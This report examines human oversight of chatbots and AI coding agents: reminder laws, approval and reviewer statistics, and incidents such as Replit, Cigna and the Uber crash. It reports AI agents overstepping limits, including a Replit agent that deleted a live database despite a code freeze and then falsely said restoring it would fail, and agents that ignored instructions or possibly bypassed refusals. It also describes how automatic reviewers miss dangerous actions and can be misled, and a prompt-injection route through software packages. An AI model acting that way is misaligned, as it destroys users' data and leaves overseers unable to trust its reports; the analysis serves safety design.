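Chatbot companies, by contrast, use timed reminders to try to prevent people from using a chatbot for too long or becoming too attached to it, so the reminders don't test anything. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a message during long sessions that asked whether it was a good time for a break and let them keep chatting. OpenAI's announcement didn't say how long a session had to be to trigger the message or give evidence that the message changed what people did.

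As passed in 2025, laws in California and New York require some reminders every three hours, but they protect different people.

| | California, SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Who must get timed reminders | Users the operator knows are minors | Users of any age in the state |
| When | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation | At the start, though no more than daily, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
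| What the reminder says | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human |

In California, operators must also tell users of any age that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but this rule doesn't require them to repeat the notice every three hours.

The laws also define companions differently. California's covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering earlier conversations and preferences, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exclude customer-service bots and some work tools. California also excludes simple voice assistants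 and game characters that can discuss only the game. A general-purpose chatbot may be harder to classify, particularly in California, where the definition depends on what the system can do.

The three-hour interval limits what the laws can achieve. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it but never reaches the three-hour mark. In New York, that person would still see a notice each day, but a 15-year-old in California with the same habit would see none of the three-hour reminders.

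Online gambling provides some evidence on whether suggesting a pause makes people stop. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared on a gambling site after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Players stopped in 0.67% of the sessions in which a plain message appeared. That rose to 1.39% when the message included facts about how few people play that long and about common false beliefs among gamblers, but nearly everybody still kept playing. Chatbot use differs from gambling, and a reminder could still lead someone to stop a little later, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a message that users can dismiss with one click.

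Another problem with reminding people that a chatbot isn't human is that many of them already know. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made this objection in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, links it to the New York and California rules. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. For these users, the reminder repeats the reason for their attachment and may not weaken it.

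A reminder could also hurt chatbot users. Some people who get emotional support from a chatbot are sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder brings this back to mind. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused the death.

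Their argument draws on research into why people confide in chatbots, not on a trial comparing users with and without reminders. It applies best to people who understand what a chatbot is. A child who doesn't, or an adult who believes a chatbot is conscious, may still need the reminder. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk is probably greater when a lonely person is seeking support than when the subject is less emotional.

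A three-hour timer can't make that distinction. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Companies could run such studies without breaking either law, because three hours is the longest interval allowed. They could randomly vary the wording or show the reminder earlier, at a calmer point in the conversation, then track users' distress and dependence as well as time spent chatting.

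## How people supervise AI agents at work: usage records, surveys and interviews

In experiments on AI agents, people mostly worked on tasks that researchers had set. Usage records cover months of people's work on their own projects, but they rarely show whether a decision was right. The most complete records come from coding agents, whose makers log what users approve, refuse and interrupt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared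 with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

These figures compare people with different amounts of experience. The most experienced were unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to trust an agent from the start. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

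Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, according to usage data in the August 2026 announcement in which Anthropic described its experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for actions.

Many users had also set up the tool to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that starts with "python". Python can run any program, including one that deletes files. It is unclear from the wording whether those percentages refer to all users or only those with rules, so the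 share with a very broad rule was either about half or about a quarter. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

### Fatigue, harmless requests or a change of method

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The broad rules and the testers' poor performance in the experiment fit that reading. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, at least 29 of every 30 refusals in the records were of harmless actions, which users presumably stopped because the agent was doing the work the wrong way.

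Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions and judged only 0.8% irreversible. An approval gate that applied only to those actions would interrupt someone about once every 125 actions.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they were not simply approving everything unread. However, a plan arrives once, before the work begins, and users can reject it just because they prefer another approach. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than average. The rejection rate is good evidence that users engage when asked what they want, but weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

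Anthropic's February study offers a third reading, in which experienced users stop approving individual actions and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons users gave for interrupting support part of this. In 32% of a large sample of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Users who interrupt are mostly steering the agent, which is useful but is not the same as guarding against harm.

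Some of the rise in interruptions may also be mechanical, because a user who approves everything automatically has no request to refuse and can only interrupt. Let *a* be the interruption rate in sessions with automatic approval and *m* the rate in the others. If experience changed nothing except the mix of sessions, then roughly

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% and 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%.

If both kinds of session have equally many turns, the solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. The change of settings could therefore explain the whole rise only if users interrupted 21 times as often in automatic sessions. That gap is large but possible. Separate rates for the two kinds of session would show how much of the rise remains for closer monitoring to explain.

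Other figures in the study suggest that people don't watch most closely where it matters. Among agents built by other companies, Claude saw some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Claude Code made up part of the difference by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% and asked for approval of an action in 11%.

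Each reading probably describes some users, but the records can't say how many.

### Sandboxes and standing rules

The makers of coding agents have responded by trying to ask users for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in its normal setting Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read files anywhere but can write only in the project folder and a temporary one, and has no network access. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits.

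A sandbox alone removes most approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until a person answered.

Those 720 are still a nuisance, because many are ordinary network requests and an agent that is supposed to work in the background can't wait for somebody to approve each one. Trębacz and colleagues argue that having to approve them makes people less safe, because some respond by giving the agent full access or writing rules that are far too broad. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command starting with "python", as did many Claude Code users. Anthropic also objects to sandboxes on practical grounds, since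 somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Standing rules let users decide in advance which actions to allow, which to refuse and which to ask about. Narrow rules work well for routine commands, such as running a project's tests, but people seem to find good rules hard to write. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the request arrived, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

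### How an automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added automatic reviewers to handle many of the remaining requests. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, sorts actions in three steps, according to the company's account of how it built the system. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that a user's narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer. Auto mode ignores very broad permission rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review. Rules to refuse an action or ask the user still apply first, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

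The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding. It checks what the action would actually do, whether that falls under one of more than 20 forbidden types, and whether the user authorised it.

Judging what the user has authorised is the hard part. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The reviewer should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was hard to reverse, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

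The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, because they may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in ordinary content to take control of an agent. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", for example, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

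According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer usually also sees the agent's messages to the user and the results of its actions, and it can look things up without changing anything. This gives it more context, but also more material that could mislead it. Anthropic found that adding such material made its own reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes.

| Results for Anthropic's first reviewer | First stage only | Both stages |
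|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer much less annoying but somewhat less safe. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer but still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

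When harmful actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates the reviewer blocks about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six are mistakes. This is tolerable only because a blocked agent normally tries another way instead of stopping work.

In OpenAI's tests, the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. The first figure measures convenience and is weak evidence of safety, because users may not have read the requests they approved. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it can't be relied on to stop a model deliberately hiding its intentions.

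### When the decision returns to the user

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied the other seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the remaining three. The user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

Both products also limit how often an agent can run into the reviewer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
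|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| After one block | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The same |
| After repeated blocks | Manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Who reviews by default | The automatic reviewer, on most plans | The user, as of May 2026 |

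If Claude Code is running without an interface for asking a user, it shuts down after repeated blocks. Codex lets the user overrule a denial for one attempt at that exact action, but the reviewer checks the attempt again, and some denials still stand. Requests to control other applications on the user's computer still go straight to the user.

Anthropic changed its defaults quickly. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer as a preview that customers had to switch on. From 14 August 2026 the reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic said that most of its other apps would follow on the same plans. Enterprise customers and developers who pay for direct access had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions still start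 in manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) reports that Codex sent requests to the user unless somebody changed the setting.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Before August, Claude Code users who kept the default settings got an approval request for nearly every command, but now they get very few.

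### Whether the change reduced harm

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the worst outcome in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting records from a company's live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

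The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the share of all sessions with serious harm also depends on how many get flagged:

harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm.

If 1% of sessions in each mode were flagged, the rates would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.024% for auto mode, making auto mode look much safer. If 3% of automatic sessions were flagged instead, their rate would be 0.072%, slightly higher than the manual rate. Auto mode loses its advantage once its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen because automatic sessions tend to run longer and because an attempt that the reviewer blocked might trigger a flag without doing any harm.

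The users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode and checks each step when a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, more of the sessions that can damage those systems will be manual, so manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the reviewer were equally good at preventing it.

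Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Here too, users chose the mode themselves, and developers who adopt a new feature early may already have been more productive or had work that suits long unattended runs. A trial that assigned the mode at random would remove this problem. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure whether the changes were any good. Fewer interruptions plausibly save time, since Claude Code now works nine times as long between them according to Vorwerck, but the 25% doesn't measure that saving.

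Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a model from OpenAI with Codex's reviewer. The test provides little evidence about how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same Anthropic models with permission checks off, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop.

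Simon Willison, an independent developer who has long warned about such attacks, agreed in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and he wanted more independent evidence. He thought no reviewer could stop one attack, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to install a second package that looks routine but steals data. He prefers to keep dangerous tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

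The customers whom Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode but have, in effect, built risk-based gates for the actions that are hardest to take back. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all coding but checks each comment that the agent writes on colleagues' work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for its own website, so they don't show how common such habits are.

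### What developers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover habits that logs don't record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved actions without close review. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords.

Being careful with code didn't predict being careful with agents' actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because code stays on the screen and developers can return to it, whereas an approval request comes in the middle of other work and requires them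 to predict the effects of an action that may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful with four types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share was between 21% and 36% of all respondents. It was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools, which is roughly the order one would hope for. Skipping close review can also be sensible when a command is familiar and harmless.

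Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, factors that might lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

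Knowing about risks probably doesn't make people careless. Some may have moved from approving to monitoring, since 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Others may tend to select more answers in any survey. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that telling developers about incidents is enough to make them read requests.

Their reasons for stepping in resemble those in Anthropic's records. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so a harmful action they missed would often be hard to trace.

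Half of the respondents both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Respondents most often rated understanding code they hadn't written as demanding (59%), closely followed by tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agents could reduce workload and still be demanding to supervise if they remove typing and routine work but leave a smaller amount of harder work, as Bainbridge described in process plants.

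Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and kept 203 of 583 responses after discarding suspicious ones, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all developers. Comparisons within the sample are more useful, and the main ones had the same direction in both groups of recruits.

### What interviews add

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. While 70.1% said they generally paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read a request carefully when it came. About a third said they skimmed it, and a fifth said they approved by default. The gap between the general and specific answers shows that self-reports are not fully reliable. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time.

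Most people reported adjusting their checks to the risk of a request, much as a risk-based gate does. About three-quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. This habit depends on noticing that a request is unusual, which becomes difficult after many similar ones. Time pressure also weakens it. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

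The interviews also revealed a problem that approval rates don't show. One person refused several requests while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or bypassed the refusal. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean "not that file" or "nothing that needs my password", but most approval requests have only one refusal button for both meanings. The same ambiguity arises whenever an automatic reviewer blocks an action and tells the agent to find another way.

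Approval also did not settle how much the agent should do. Another interviewee let an agent work in a whole folder and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Its permissions allowed those changes, but the interviewee had not asked for them. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have approved because they were tired or in a hurry. This conclusion applies directly to any agent that uses past approvals to decide what to stop asking about.

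In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, approval was one part of how 17 developers worked with agents. They also set limits before starting, planned with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the results. They used shortcuts in their reviews. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and one thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code. Some skimmed for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent and check its work least when they were using an unfamiliar programming library or language. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when both agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

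These developers rarely watched an agent at work, which seems to contradict the 57% in Wu and colleagues' survey and the 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents who said they interrupt or redirect agents. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the developers in July and August 2025, when they mostly gave agents small, quick tasks. In addition, 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company. People may also overstate in surveys how closely they watch agents. The evidence that developers have replaced approval with close monitoring is therefore weaker than the evidence that they have stopped approving carefully.

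### Supporting the overseer or asking less

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that people need to supervise them. Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers. According to the paper, people who hand work to an agent get less practice at doing it and at weighing evidence. They must also judge plans, actions and explanations that arrive faster than they can follow. As they tire, they approve more readily. If a developer then trains the system on those approvals, the system may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make approval easier still.

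Mitchell and colleagues propose that designers take the overseer's judgement and skill as seriously as the agent's abilities. While it works, the agent could ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation, group related actions into one batch for review, or plant known errors to check whether users are still paying attention. Employers could rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring people's attention is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

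The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues makes a stronger case for some steps of its argument than for others. There is good evidence that people approve carelessly. The evidence that using agents erodes skill comes largely from studies of chatbots and older automation and from people's own reports. Nobody has shown the training loop at work in a coding agent, and the closest parallel is the version of GPT-4o that became more flattering after OpenAI added users' ratings to its training. Mitchell and colleagues also haven't tested their proposals together on people who supervise agents.

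They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The second is that better logs and explanations would help, to which they reply that tired people don't read them. The third is that better training will make models trustworthy. They reply that this training may depend partly on human ratings, which are no better than the raters' attention.

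The companies draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fatigue. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Trębacz and colleagues would have a reviewer handle routine requests, and hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. Both companies have an interest in this answer, because they sell agents that are more useful when they stop less. They also have a strong practical point, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with no checks at all, and friction meant to sharpen people's judgement could drive more of them to that setting. An employer can forbid the setting, but nobody can make a developer who works alone rotate tasks or practise without AI.

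The two sides agree more about routine requests than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it, and their list includes automatic checks. The two sides disagree about what should happen to the person once the routine requests are gone. In OpenAI's snapshot, that person answers three requests in 10,000 actions, probably with little idea of what the agent has been doing, and never sees the 713 that the reviewer let through.

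Reviewing a sample of those 713 afterwards would give the person some practice and the company some warning. If seven of them were mistakes, someone who checked 20 at random would have only about an 18% chance of seeing one. After 50 such samples, they would have seen about ten mistakes, enough to learn what the reviewer tends to miss, but too late to prevent the damage.

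## Incident reports: approvals skipped, given blindly or never requested

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. (Developers call letting an agent act without asking "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".) Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing that it had any effect.

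Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, automatic approval was on, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, the user received an approval request that did not show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. The model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports and the software around the model in 218, so many reports had more than one cause.

An approval gate would not have prevented all 80 automatic cases. If the users had reviewed those actions and caught the same share as Anthropic's testers did (13.6%), they would have stopped about 11. But some had switched off a protection that would have worked without their attention. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

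### Requests that hide the effect

The 31 uninformative requests are a different problem, because even a careful reader could have approved them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which carries out whatever instructions are in the file `setup.py`. Developers often run such files, usually to install something. But the request would look the same if the file also copied the user's passwords to a stranger.

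Opening the file doesn't always help. The command `cargo build` assembles a program written in Rust, including any components that other people wrote. If one of those components is malicious, its script can read the key the user uses to log in to other computers. To approve the command knowingly, the user would have to inspect every component first.

In the earlier rule for when to ask, *q* is the user's chance of catching a harmful action. Here it is close to zero, even for a well-rested user. Asking less often or planting tests won't raise it much, because the user lacks information rather than attention.

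Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the command run but holds its changes aside. The user later sees which files the command changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS asks beforehand only about access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would still have to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. However, YoloFS can hold back only file changes, not an email or a change to a database on another company's computers.

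### Replit: an instruction instead of a gate

In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app it was building with Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, also quotes a written rule about showing changes before implementing them.

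Both were instructions to the agent rather than approval gates, and nothing outside the agent stopped it from going ahead. This weakness is common. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the software had removed the instruction from the text available to the model when shortening a long session.

The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. A user who believed this claim would have given up on recoverable data, so a product should show what can be restored without relying on what the agent says.

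Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases, where the agent works, from production ones. It also improved its restore function and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. The Stack adds that Replit was preparing staging environments, separate copies for trying out changes. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

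None of these measures required approval for each database command. Separating the databases protects users even when they are asleep or tired, which no approval request can do. Changes must still reach the live database eventually, so a decision is still needed, but there is one clear point at which to ask for it.

Masad confirmed the deletion, but many of the other details came from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own explanations. Those explanations are poor evidence of why the deletion happened, since the agent was wrong about the restore.

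### Cigna: denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors at the insurer Cigna used this approval gate hundreds of thousands of times. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a doctor, who signs the denial.

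Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and described signing off on 50 claims in ten seconds.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At one minute each, they would have taken about 2,000 hours to review, a full working year. Individual carelessness can't explain denials on this scale. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves. A proper review would therefore have made many denials pointless for the insurer.

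Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, not artificial intelligence, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said the review took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, and that most patients paid nothing extra. In a longer statement, it said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the process, that doctors reviewed the mismatches, and that the patient's doctor could appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

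These points limit the likely harm, and a mismatch may sometimes be so clear that a doctor needs little time. But the 94% were claims that needed no doctor's signature, and the dispute is about the rest. Cigna did not give another figure in either statement for how long its doctors spent on those.

Appeals can correct a careless denial, but only if patients file them. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. In an internal document, Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If people with wrongly denied claims appealed at the same rate, 95% of those mistakes would stand.

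Patients sued, and the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. The judge reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not "even provide oversight for the algorithm". A court must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna did. The judge also found no evidence that PxDx was involved in three of the plaintiffs' denials. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

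### Tempe: a monitor with nothing to approve

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The system had no approval step, so the car kept going unless the operator intervened.

The car rarely needed help. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the automation on. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

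| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, but never classified her correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid hitting her.

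The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called long visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras filming its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. If a second operator had looked away as often as the first, but independently, both would have been looking away at the same time only about 12% of the time.

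Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Afterwards, Uber put the second operator back and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These changes helped the operator stay attentive and made safety less dependent on the operator's attention.

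### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full. Much like a user who approves `python3 setup.py`, they made a decision without seeing the fact that mattered.

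The Tempe operator fits the idea less well, because watching the road was the job and the operator could have done it. Still, the legal consequences were lopsided. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The operator may deserve blame for watching a show, but the company also deserves blame for relying on one person whom it rarely checked.

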